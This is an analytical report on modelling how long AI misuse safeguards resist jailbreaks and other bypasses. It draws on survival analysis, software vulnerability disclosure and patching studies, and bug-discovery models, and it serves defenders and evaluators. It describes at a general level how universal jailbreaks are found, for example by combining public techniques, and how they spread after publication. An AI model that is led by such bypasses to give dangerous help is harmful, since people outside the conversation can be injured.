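# Misuse Safeguard Bypass as a Hazard That Changes Over a Model's Deployment

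## What does it mean for a safeguard to fail over time?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from an AI model, such as working malware or guidance on building a chemical weapon. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use smaller AI systems called classifiers to check users' messages and the model's responses and block any that look dangerous. They also ban accounts, and some verify users' identities before granting access. After release, people keep finding ways past these safeguards and developers keep closing the gaps, so a model's protection in its sixth month may differ a good deal from its protection on the first day. Statisticians have long had methods for analyzing the time until an event such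 as a bypass. They developed these methods to study deaths, and engineers later used them to study breakdowns.

A bypass is a method that gets past a deployed model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through the user's input to the model. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms, but the wider term is worth keeping because it also covers methods such as defeating an identity check, which is not a jailbreak.

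A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes much the same distinction. Anthropic adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only requests that the classifiers were blocking out of caution and that were probably harmless. The company expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. Any statement about how long a safeguard lasts therefore needs to specify the severity of the jailbreak, since a minor one may take days to find and a universal one months.

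A red team is a group of people engaged to search for bypasses so that the developer can fix them. Before release, red teams mostly measure how much effort a bypass takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes two tests on requests about biological misuse, performed six months apart on two leading systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took over 7 hours and a newly developed universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed record, with a curve for each red team member that relates time spent to harmful requests fulfilled.

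Such tests may also cover only some of the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers test safeguards both individually and in combination. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus on the model itself and omit some other safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. The test result is the number of hours particular people worked against the safeguards as they stood that week. It doesn't show when the safeguards would fail, so evaluators need further methods to turn it into a statement about a year of deployment.

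### Survival, hazard and the chance over a year

Let T be the time from a model's release until some event, for now the first discovery of a universal jailbreak by anyone. The survival function is the probability that the event has not occurred by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a safeguard has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which the safeguard fails at time t, given that it has not failed yet. A safeguard that has lasted until t fails within the next short interval of length Δ with probability of about h(t) × Δ. The hazard rate is a rate, not a probability, so it has a unit, such as "per month", and can be larger than 1.

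The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazard from release up to t, or the area under the curve of h:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

In each short interval S loses a fraction h(t) × Δ of whatever is left of it, so its slope is −h(t)S(t). Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), and therefore

1 − S(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

The left-hand side is the cumulative bypass probability, the chance that someone finds at least one bypass of the stated severity within the period.

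If bypasses are discovered at a constant rate of 0.05 a month (an invented figure), the cumulative hazard over 12 months is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. The 0.6 is the expected number of discoveries if they keep coming at that rate, and it is higher than the chance of at least one because some years would contain two or three. The chance is just under 5% in any single month, but it reaches 70% over 24 months. Because the rate is constant, a model that gets through its first year without a discovery still has a 45% chance of one in its second.

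The expected number comes from a Poisson process, which models events that occur repeatedly and independently. With a constant rate λ, the number of events in a period of length t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. For the invented rate, this gives a 55% chance of no discovery in the year, 33% of exactly one and 12% of two or more. Independence is a strong assumption for jailbreaks. People can develop variations of a published method, so discoveries may cluster, with more months that have few or none and more that have many than the Poisson formula predicts.

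The rate can also change with time. The expected number of events is then the area under the rate curve, and the chance of at least one is still 1 − exp(−area). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate is 0.02 a month for the first six months and 0.08 for the next six. The area is 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6, so the chance over the whole year is the same 45%. After six months, though, the chance is 11%, compared with 26% under the constant rate. An analyst who measured the rate correctly over the first six months and assumed it would continue would estimate 21% for the full year, less than half the true figure.

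Real records are usually incomplete, and incomplete knowledge of when an event happened is called censoring. The most common form is right-censoring, where observation ends before the event. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* of June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff and outside testers had searched that model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that universal jailbreaks will likely be found eventually. These claims are compatible because the search establishes only a lower limit on the effort required to find one. In interval-censoring, an event is known only to have happened within some period. For example, a developer that checks online forums once a month may know only that a jailbreak appeared between two checks.

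Dropping censored cases, or counting them as successes, distorts the estimate. Suppose a study follows five models for 12 months. Two have their safeguards bypassed, in months 3 and 7. One is retired in month 5 without a bypass, and the other two still have not been bypassed when the study ends. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each failure, it takes the fraction of models still under observation that survive, then multiplies these fractions. The fraction is 4/5 in month 3 and 2/3 in month 7, because the retired model is no longer under observation. Estimated survival at 12 months is therefore 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53, a bypass probability of 47%. Counting all the censored models as safe would give 40%, and dropping them would give 100%.

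The estimator assumes that the reason for ending observation is unrelated to the hazard. That assumption fails when a developer withdraws a model because it suspects a bypass. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after release when the US government acted on a reported jailbreak. Recording that suspension as an ordinary end of observation would make safeguards look more durable than they are.

### Which event to count

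So far, T has stood for the time when anyone first discovers a bypass. A model could instead use the time when a malicious user discovers it, somebody publishes it, the developer receives a report of it, the developer fixes it, or someone uses it to do harm. A model that counts only a malicious user's own discovery will leave out cases where that user learns the method from someone else.

Some of these events may never happen. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors provide no channel for reporting flaws. Reporting a flaw does not guarantee a fix either. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recounts that Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. When an event may never happen,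 its survival curve levels off above zero.

Having a jailbreak technique is also different from doing damage with it. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, separately scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much work it takes to turn that technique into a running attack.

The table shows the timeline of one hypothetical bypass, in days since release. The last three columns give the value of the survival curve on days 60, 85 and 100 for each choice of event. With a single deployment, the curve is 1 until the event and 0 afterwards.

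| Event counted | Day (invented) | S(60) | S(85) | S(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First discovery by anyone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery by a malicious user | 75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful use | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publication | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report to the developer | 96 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fix | 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On day 85, an observer who relied on public posts would still count the safeguards as intact, five days after someone had used the bypass to do harm. Over many deployments, the steps would fall on different days and average out into six sloping curves. The curve for first discovery could never lie above the others, because nobody can use, publish, report or fix a bypass that nobody has found. Unlike in the other curves, an early drop in the curve for the fix is desirable.

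The same timeline yields several durations that are easy to confuse. The bypass worked for 80 days after its first discovery, and the developer repaired it 14 days after receiving a report. The exposure window, which runs from when someone who might misuse a bypass has it until it stops working, was 35 days. The developer could therefore truthfully advertise a two-week repair time even though the malicious user had a working bypass for five weeks.

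### Which clock to use

"Time" in these formulas can be measured in search effort or conversation turns as well as calendar time. For a red team, search effort is the hours, queries or money spent looking for bypasses. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count the attack strategies tried before the first success. Other researchers count turns within one conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) records the first turn at which a model's answer falls below a safety threshold. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also counts turns, but it records the first wrong answer, which is not a jailbreak.

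On a clock that moves in whole steps, the hazard becomes an ordinary probability. Talokar and colleagues define it as the chance that strategy number s succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Survival through k steps is then a product:

S(k) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

With an invented hazard of 1% a turn, a model gives way somewhere in a ten-turn conversation with a probability of 9.6%.

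A rate measured on one clock has no meaning on another until someone supplies a conversion. To get from search effort to the calendar, let r(t) be the discovery rate per hour of search and e(t) the hours of search per month. Then

h(t) = r(t) × e(t)

Suppose r is 0.001 per hour, an invented figure. If people spend 50 hours a month searching, the calendar rate is 0.05 a month, as in the earlier example, and the chance of a discovery within a year is 45%. If they spend 5,000 hours a month searching the same safeguards, the rate is 5 a month, and the chance of a discovery within the first month exceeds 99%.

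e(t) is the hard part to estimate because nobody outside observes it directly and its hours are not interchangeable. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its own expert took to develop a similar attack. Effort is also duplicated when a thousand people all try the same familiar trick. Making the hours comparable would require weighting them by skill and discounting duplicated effort, and both adjustments involve guesswork.

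Per-turn success rates are even harder to convert into monthly rates. The conversion would require the number of conversations in which someone attempts misuse, their length, and how correlated their outcomes are. If outcomes were independent, a 9.6% chance of success in each conversation would make at least one success almost certain after a hundred attempts. If instead the model resists a given approach either every time or never, repeating that approach a hundred times adds almost nothing to the chance of success from the first attempt. A per-turn curve also restarts with each new conversation, whereas a universal jailbreak, once known, remains available until the developer fixes it.

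### Why the rate moves after release

Writing the hazard as r(t) × e(t) helps sort the reasons it might change. The simplest is that more people search for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues write that safeguard effectiveness can change after deployment because many more people can then reach the model and try to bypass its safeguards. Most of these people need not intend any harm, since a jailbreak that a hobbyist shares works equally well for a malicious user. For Fable 5, Anthropic compared thousands of hours of testing before release with a deployment to hundreds of millions of people. How many of those people search, and how hard, is unknown, but an average of only a tiny fraction of an hour each would exceed the testers' total.

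The number of bypasses found in an hour of searching may also change. Each published technique gives later searchers more to build on, including those who could not have invented it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research by one of them that combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models. New methods of attack can also make searching more productive against many models at once, and CNAS observes that the advantage has shifted back and forth between attackers and defenders.

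Updates can strengthen safeguards that have weakened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term "maintenance safeguards" for measures that keep the others effective over time, and recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can erode safeguards that were strong enough at release. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment in which the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly identified jailbreaks. Each repair removes one bypass and perhaps similar ones, and if searchers find the easy ones first, the rest should each take longer to find. However, an update can also introduce a new weakness, and attackers adapt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies describes attacks growing more sophisticated as defences improve.

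Whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant therefore has to be measured. If people spend twice as many hours searching for bypasses but find half as many per hour, the number found per calendar day stays the same. Someone who tracked only the search hours or only the yield per hour would expect it to change.

When data from several models are pooled, the average hazard can fall even if no safeguard changes, because the weaker models tend to fail first. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems can be bypassed with basic, widely accessible jailbreaks, while others take specialists many hours. As an invented example, suppose half the models in a group have a constant hazard of 0.2 a month and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.02. The average hazard at release is 0.11. After a year, most of the weak models have failed, the strong ones make up about nine-tenths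 of the survivors, and the average hazard among survivors is about 0.04.

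## What did software security learn about the time between a flaw and its fix?

Software companies have repaired flaws in released products for decades, and researchers have measured how long the repairs take and what attackers do in the meantime. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules, for instance by running commands on another person's computer. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. For AI models, the nearest equivalent of an exploit is a jailbreak and that of a patch is a safeguard update, although the match is imperfect.

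### From faulty code to installed patch

A vulnerability arises when a programmer makes a mistake, testers miss it and the company ships the software. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) measures the vulnerability's life from deployment and excludes the time the flaw spends in internal development. Discovery comes next, but often nobody can establish when it happened, because the discoverer may never tell anyone.

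Disclosure is when the discoverer of a flaw reveals its details to others, who may be only the vendor (the company that makes the software) or everyone who reads a public mailing list. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) therefore gives separate dates for when the vendor learns of the flaw and when it is publicly disclosed. The paper defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure.

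Someone may write an exploit at any time after the flaw's discovery. Arbaugh and his co-authors add a stage called scripting, when an attacker automates the exploit or writes instructions that people with little skill can follow.

The vendor also has to write a patch. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) compared the disclosure and patch dates of 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs. The average delay per program ranged from 9 to 73 days, with a mean of 52 across the five. Developers patched 43% of the flaws within a week, but a third took more than 30 days. Bug reports for 21 of the flaws help explain the slow cases. Nine of the 21 needed two to six attempts to fix, and for one flaw the last attempt came 96 days after the first.

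Users waiting for a patch can sometimes switch off the affected feature. Huang and colleagues found such a workaround for only a quarter of the vulnerabilities they checked, and many of these disabled more than necessary. For a flaw in one of a web server's login methods, the only available setting turned off all of them.

The vendor doesn't control the last step, because each owner has to install the patch, and some never do. Delay can be sensible, since more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own in one study that Bilge and Dumitras cite. Owners can also delay because patching is so much work. A typical Windows user at the time had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms.

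Arbaugh and colleagues call a machine "hardened" when its owner has installed every available security fix and "vulnerable" when at least one is missing. Under that definition, a machine can count as hardened even if it has a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

### When do attacks peak?

In his computer security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) proposed the term "window of exposure" for the period in which a flaw is dangerous. He divided it into five phases: before discovery, between discovery and announcement, after the announcement, after someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and after the vendor releases a patch. The danger grows as more people become able to exploit the flaw, most quickly once the tool is available. It shrinks as people install the patch, but Schneier (2001) wrote in the same newsletter that it never falls back to zero.

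Schneier measures his window as the area under a graph of danger against time, so a day when thousands of people have an attack tool counts for more than a day when only the discoverer can use the flaw. The exposure window defined earlier for bypasses is a length of time, not weighted by the number of attackers. Schneier drew his curve from experience and did not fit it to data.

Arbaugh and colleagues began with a similar hypothesis, that intrusions rise after a flaw is discovered and fall once a patch is available. They tested it on records from 1996 to 1999 held by the CERT Coordination Center, an American organization that collects reports of computer attacks. They chose the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents, read the summary of each incident, and counted only those with clear evidence of a successful intrusion. One of the three cases, in the email system IMAP, turned out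 to combine two flaws.

| Flaw | Disclosure | First known attack script | Reported intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, a program supplied with web servers | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | Rose sharply from August 1996 and continued until November 1998 |
| IMAP, first flaw | 2 March 1997 | 1 May 1997 | Continued for a year or more, counting both IMAP flaws |
| IMAP, second flaw | 10 July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | Mostly indistinguishable from the first flaw's in the records |
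| BIND, which translates internet names into addresses | 8 April 1998 | Almost two months later | Lasted about six months |

In each case study, the patch was available at least a month before victims reported intrusions, so its release did not start a decline in intrusions. The large increase came after someone had scripted the attack. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation sets off widespread intrusions, and that system owners could have prevented almost all the reported ones by installing available patches.

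Their choice of cases favors this result, because the flaws with the most reported incidents tend to be those that unskilled attackers used in bulk. A skilled intruder who quietly broke into a few machines would add little to the count. Reporting was also voluntary, and the researchers suspected that both attackers and administrators lost interest in old flaws, which would make the later counts too low.

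Even so, the attacks tapered off slowly. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, fitted one formula to the incidents in all three cases:

C = I + S × √M

Here C is the cumulative number of reported incidents, M is the time since attackers started using the exploit, and I and S are constants fitted to each case. The number of new reports per month is the slope, S/(2√M), which at 16 months is still a quarter of its value at one month. A developer who assumed that attacks would stop soon after a fix would fail to anticipate most of the later incidents in such a case.

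### Attacks before disclosure

CERT's records depend on a victim noticing an intrusion and linking it to a particular flaw, so they contain little about attacks on flaws not yet disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, looked back at that period using the company's history of the program files, both harmless and malicious, that consenting customers downloaded. The history began in February 2008 and held 32 billion reports from 11 million computers on about 300 million files.

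The researchers matched vulnerabilities whose disclosure dates were public to malicious files that Symantec's antivirus products could detect by the time of the study. They then searched the download history for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, it had been used in a zero-day attack.

They found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaws were disclosed, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Fifteen of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 computers in the sample, while the other three affected between 20,000 and 1.5 million.

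These durations are probably too short. The download history starts in February 2008, so an attack on a flaw disclosed that December could appear to have lasted ten months at most. For two of the 18 flaws, the first malicious file dates from that first month, which suggests that the attacks began earlier. This is left-censoring, in which the starting event happens before observation begins. The study also includes only disclosed flaws, so it misses any that attackers were still using secretly in 2012, and those attacks may have lasted the longest.

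The count of 18 includes only the zero-days this method could detect, so it is not an estimate of how many existed. The method missed 24 of the 31 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts had already reported for those years. It worked poorly on attacks through websites, exploits hidden in documents and malware that changed with each copy. Highly targeted attacks could also be missing from even a sample of 11 million computers.

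After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. Part of the increase may come from the measurement, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But the number of distinct malicious files exploiting each flaw also rose steeply, and the researchers attributed most of that rise to other attackers reusing exploits that had already worked.

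Attacks are therefore most numerous after disclosure, although the most damaging ones may come earlier. A zero-day attack on a few well-chosen organizations can do more harm than thousands of clumsy attempts. Attackers who expect to lose an exploit may also hurry to use it. In 2011, the attackers who breached the security company RSA sent their exploit file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed.

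### How long does a secret flaw stay secret?

A government agency that keeps a vulnerability secret for its own spying leaves everyone else exposed if an adversary finds the same flaw. That risk depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already knows about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND tried to measure rediscovery in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They explained in a Black Hat conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that they had an unusual data set of 207 exploits from one private group.

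The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, according to The Intercept (2017), and another quarter lasted less than 18 months before a patch or software upgrade made them useless. Flaws did not disappear faster when they were severe or when they were in widely available programs rather than obscure ones.

The survival formulas given earlier allow a rough check on how the hazard changed with age. If the hazard were constant, a mean life of 6.9 years would imply a rate of 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year. About 20% of exploits would then fail within 18 months, and 23% would survive for ten years. Both figures are close to the reported quarters, though slightly more exploits failed early than a constant rate predicts. An exploit that had lasted five years was therefore not obviously closer to failing than a new one, but three summary figures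 are too few to rule out changes in between.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, less than half the 13.5% of exploits that would fail in their first year at the constant rate above. One likely reason is that an exploit can also stop working when a vendor rewrites the code for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

The chance of rediscovery also depends on the length of the period. At a steady 5.7% a year, it would be 1.4% over 90 days and 44% over ten years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives RAND's own figure for the first 90 days as less than 1%.

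Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate of rediscovery. They looked for duplicate reports of flaws in vendors' records for the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The first version of their study covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put the rate within a year at 15% to 20%, as Naked Security reported. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The revised version gives 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

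Comparing 12.7% with 5.7% understates the gap. If 60% of Chrome's rediscoveries came in the first month, people rediscovered at least 6.5% of its recorded flaws in that month. RAND's figure for three months is under 1%.

Much of the difference arises because the two samples contained different kinds of flaws. RAND's flaws came from specialists who had turned them into working exploits and had good reason to prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and colleagues used flaws that researchers had reported to vendors. Many of these researchers work for bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reports. They often search the same popular products with similar tools, so when a new version contains a fairly easy mistake, several may find it within days.

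The studies also followed the flaws for different lengths of time. Once a vendor has fixed a reported flaw, people have little reason to report it again. Repeat reports in the Chrome and Android data may therefore cluster early partly because the flaws were fixed quickly. An exploit in a private collection, by contrast, can remain usable and open to rediscovery for years.

Neither study directly measured how often two hostile groups secretly hold the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart could observe an outside discovery only if it became public, so their figures omit any rival that found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare points out that their measure might also overstate the overlap, since the public may find flaws that a particular adversary does not. It adds that the sample was small and may have been unusual.

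Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, also questioned the long lifetimes. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average in his experience was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He said that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. If he was right, an average that included older exploits would overstate how long a new one would last. Lifetimes also vary by the kind of software. Another RAND report gives average vulnerability life spans of about three years for IT infrastructure, longer than for the other categories it examined.

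If a developer takes a month to act on a private report, the probability that someone else finds the same flaw in that month is about 0.5% at RAND's yearly rate and at least 13% at Android's. A universal jailbreak that took an expert weeks to develop may be closer to the flaws in RAND's collection. One that combines familiar tricks on a popular chatbot is probably closer to the Android flaws, because many people are likely to try similar combinations.

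### From disclosure to exploitation

Disclosure also alerts attackers who did not already know about a flaw, and they may need time to build an exploit. Bilge and Dumitras measured this delay for flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers eventually used, excluding zero-days. For 42% of these flaws, exploits appeared on customers' computers within 30 days of disclosure. An earlier study by Stefan Frei, which they cite, found that 94% of the exploits in public archives were dated within 30 days of disclosure. Those archives include demonstrations that nobody may ever have used in an attack, so Frei's figure is better evidence of how fast people can write exploits than of how fast they attack.

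A patch can also help attackers, because the difference between the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. They can then build an exploit for machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Some attacks come almost immediately. In 2004, the Witty worm, a self-spreading program, appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. That speed led analysts to suspect that the attacker already had a working exploit.

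These measurements predate AI systems that could do much of the work of finding flaws or writing exploits, so they cannot show whether such systems have shortened the delay by 2026. There is good reason to expect some effect, because automating the analysis of patches would reduce the time attackers need after disclosure. Rediscovery could also become more common if many people searched the same code with the same few AI models, since they would tend to find the same flaws.

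Vendors can also use AI to find flaws and write patches. In Huang and colleagues' study, writing the patch took 89% of the repair time for the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to create, so AI could shorten such repairs considerably. But faster patch writing would not protect a machine whose owner ignores the patch. For software that people run themselves, the time between a patch's release and its installation could become a larger share of the total exposure even as the total shrinks.

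### Is a safeguard update like a patch?

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so when the developer changes a classifier or replaces the model, the change applies to everyone who uses that service without their having to install anything. This removes the long tail in the CERT data and can make exposure much shorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor releases a patch 14 days after attackers obtain an exploit, and that half of the unpatched machines install it every 30 days. The average machine is then exposed for about 57 days, of which 43 are spent waiting for installation. A hosted model repaired equally quickly is exposed for 14 days.

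The saving depends on the developer updating every copy of the model. A jailbreak can keep working on an older version still available to business customers, or on a copy on a partner's servers, after the main service is fixed. In an ordinary software attack, the victim's own machine has to be vulnerable, so each installed patch protects someone. But a person misusing an AI model needs only one vulnerable copy to get help, and the victims may never have used the model.

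Hosting also gives the developer better evidence of past attacks. Bilge and Dumitras had to reconstruct attacks from files on millions of customers' computers. A developer that keeps records of conversations can search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak, if its privacy rules allow this and it can recognize the method in different wording. Attackers cannot compare a hosted model's internals before and after an update, as they can with patched software, but they can test whether a jailbreak still works and adjust it if it doesn't.

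Repairing the weakness itself is usually harder. A programmer can often trace a software vulnerability to a particular mistake, and the patches in Huang and colleagues' study changed an average of only 54 lines of code. A model's tendency to refuse comes from training and has no equivalent lines of code to correct. A jailbreak is often one of a family of related methods, so training the model to resist one may leave others working. Barton-Cooper's research, described earlier, shows how large these families can be.

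As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak has ten variants and an update has an 80% chance of stopping each one independently. The chance that the update stops all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In practice the outcomes would be correlated, since an update that addresses the common weakness might stop every variant, and one that only recognizes the reported wording might stop almost none. A developer that tests only the jailbreak it received may therefore record the flaw as fixed while other variants still work. Variants also make rediscovery harder to define, because two people with different wordings may have found the same underlying weakness.

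A developer can also use a classifier to block a whole subject until a better fix is ready. This resembles a workaround that switches off a software feature, and it has the same drawback, since people with harmless questions lose access too. It may stop more attacks than a software workaround does, because the classifier can detect a dangerous subject in a response without recognizing the method that produced it. But a jailbreak that also gets past the classifier would still work.

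The scripting stage may also be much shorter for jailbreaks. Attackers took months to automate the phf exploit after its disclosure, which gave software owners time to act before intrusions rose, though they mostly wasted it. Unskilled users may be able to use a text-only jailbreak as soon as someone publishes it, because they can copy it. Other jailbreaks require skill or repeated adjustment, so the delay between publication and widespread use will vary. When the delay is short, the developer has little time to respond.

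The advantages of central repair do not apply to models with released weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computer. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people switch to it or delete their old copies. Owners of ordinary software have a reason to install a patch because it protects them, but someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the version that a jailbreak works on.

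Arbaugh and colleagues say that a vulnerability dies when the number of systems it can exploit becomes insignificant, either because owners patch or retire them or because attackers lose interest. For models with released weights, only the loss of interest is likely, perhaps because newer models are more useful to them. A jailbreak still works on every old copy, so its exposure window, in the sense used here, never closes.

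## Can models of software flaw discovery predict how many jailbreaks remain?

A developer that has fixed a dozen jailbreaks would like to know how many are left. Software engineers have asked the same question about bugs since the early 1970s. They usually use a reliability growth model, a formula that predicts future failures from the times of past ones in a program whose faults are being fixed as they are found. Companies use these models to decide how much more testing a product needs and to estimate how many faults it still contains.

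Researchers later applied the formulas to security flaws and called the results vulnerability discovery models. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), Alhazmi and Malaiya pointed out that vulnerabilities are found differently from ordinary bugs. A company's testers look for ordinary bugs systematically before release. People inside and outside the company look for vulnerabilities throughout the product's life, and they put in more effort when the product is more popular. In that respect, jailbreaks are closer to vulnerabilities than to ordinary bugs.

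### Four models of discovery

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. Suppose a program starts with N faults, testers find each one at the same rate φ per hour, and programmers remove each fault perfectly as soon as it appears. After i discoveries, N − i faults remain, and the hazard rate for the next discovery is

h = φ(N − i)

The average wait for that discovery is 1/h. With 10 faults and a φ of 0.01 (both invented), testers wait an average of 10 hours for the first fault and 100 hours between the ninth and the last. An analyst estimates N from how quickly the observed gaps between discoveries lengthen.

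Goel and Okumoto (1979) described the same process with a smooth curve. Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, a the expected total and b the discovery rate per fault. The rate of discovery is proportional to the number of faults left:

dm/dt = b(a − m)

Starting from m(0) = 0, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

The Jelinski–Moranda model has the same average curve as the Goel–Okumoto model, with N in place of a and φ in place of b, because each fault is still hidden at time t with probability exp(−φt). Jelinski–Moranda assumes a fixed total number of faults, so finding unusually many in the first week leaves fewer to find later. In Goel–Okumoto, the total varies randomly around a, and the numbers found in separate periods are independent Poisson counts. An unusually productive first week therefore doesn't change the forecast for the second, provided the analyst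 already knows a and b.

Musa and Okumoto proposed a logarithmic curve in 1984:

m(t) = ln(1 + ct)/d

The logarithmic model's slope, c/(d(1 + ct)), equals (c/d) × exp(−dm). Each discovery therefore lowers the rate by the same fraction, 1 − exp(−d), so early repairs reduce it by more in absolute terms than late ones. This makes sense if testers find the most troublesome faults first. The logarithm never levels off, so the model has no finite total. Alhazmi and Malaiya found its constants hard to interpret physically, but noted that the model is often among the better-fitting ones.

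Alhazmi and Malaiya's own model allows for changes in attention. Few people examine a new operating system, more do as it gains users, and interest fades when a newer version replaces it. They represent this with

dm/dt = A × m × (B − m)

where B is the number of vulnerabilities people will eventually find. The factor B − m shrinks as the pool empties, while the factor m stands in for growing attention. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

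m(t) = B/(BC × exp(−ABt) + 1)

A and C are constants fitted to the data. Discovery is fastest when people have found half the total. Treating m as attention is a convenience, since the formula includes no measurement of users or hours spent searching.

| Model | Total number of flaws | Ease of discovery | Effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | Fixed and finite | Equal | Removes the flaw and adds none |
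| Goel–Okumoto | Finite, with expected value a | Equal | Removes the flaw and adds none |
| Musa–Okumoto | No limit | Unequal, with easier flaws tending to come first | Each discovery lowers the rate by the same fraction |
| Alhazmi–Malaiya | Finite, B | Equal at any moment, but changing with attention | Each flaw counts once and no new ones appear |

### Two forecasts from one bounty

Suppose a developer runs a bug bounty on its safeguards and fixes every jailbreak immediately. Participants find 8 jailbreaks in the first 100 hours of search and 4 in the next 100.

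Under the Goel–Okumoto model, the number of new jailbreaks found halves with each 100 hours, so exp(−100b) = 1/2 and b is about 0.0069 per hour. The 8 jailbreaks found in the first 100 hours are half the expected total, so a = 16. The developer has found 12 and would expect to find 4 more.

Fitting the Musa–Okumoto curve to the bounty's results requires ln(1 + 100c)/d = 8 and ln(1 + 200c)/d = 12. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates d and gives (1 + 100c)³ = (1 + 200c)². The solution is c ≈ 0.0162 per hour, which gives d ≈ 0.120. Both curves match the results exactly, but they diverge as the search continues.

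| Hours of search | Total found, Goel–Okumoto | Total found, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 300 | 14 | 14.7 |
| 500 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 42.3 |

Another 100 hours of bounty would barely help the developer choose between the models, because they predict 2 and 2.7 further discoveries, and chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. By 1,000 hours, the probability of finding at least one more jailbreak in the following 100 hours is 0.8% under Goel–Okumoto and 53% under Musa–Okumoto, so the choice matters a great deal.

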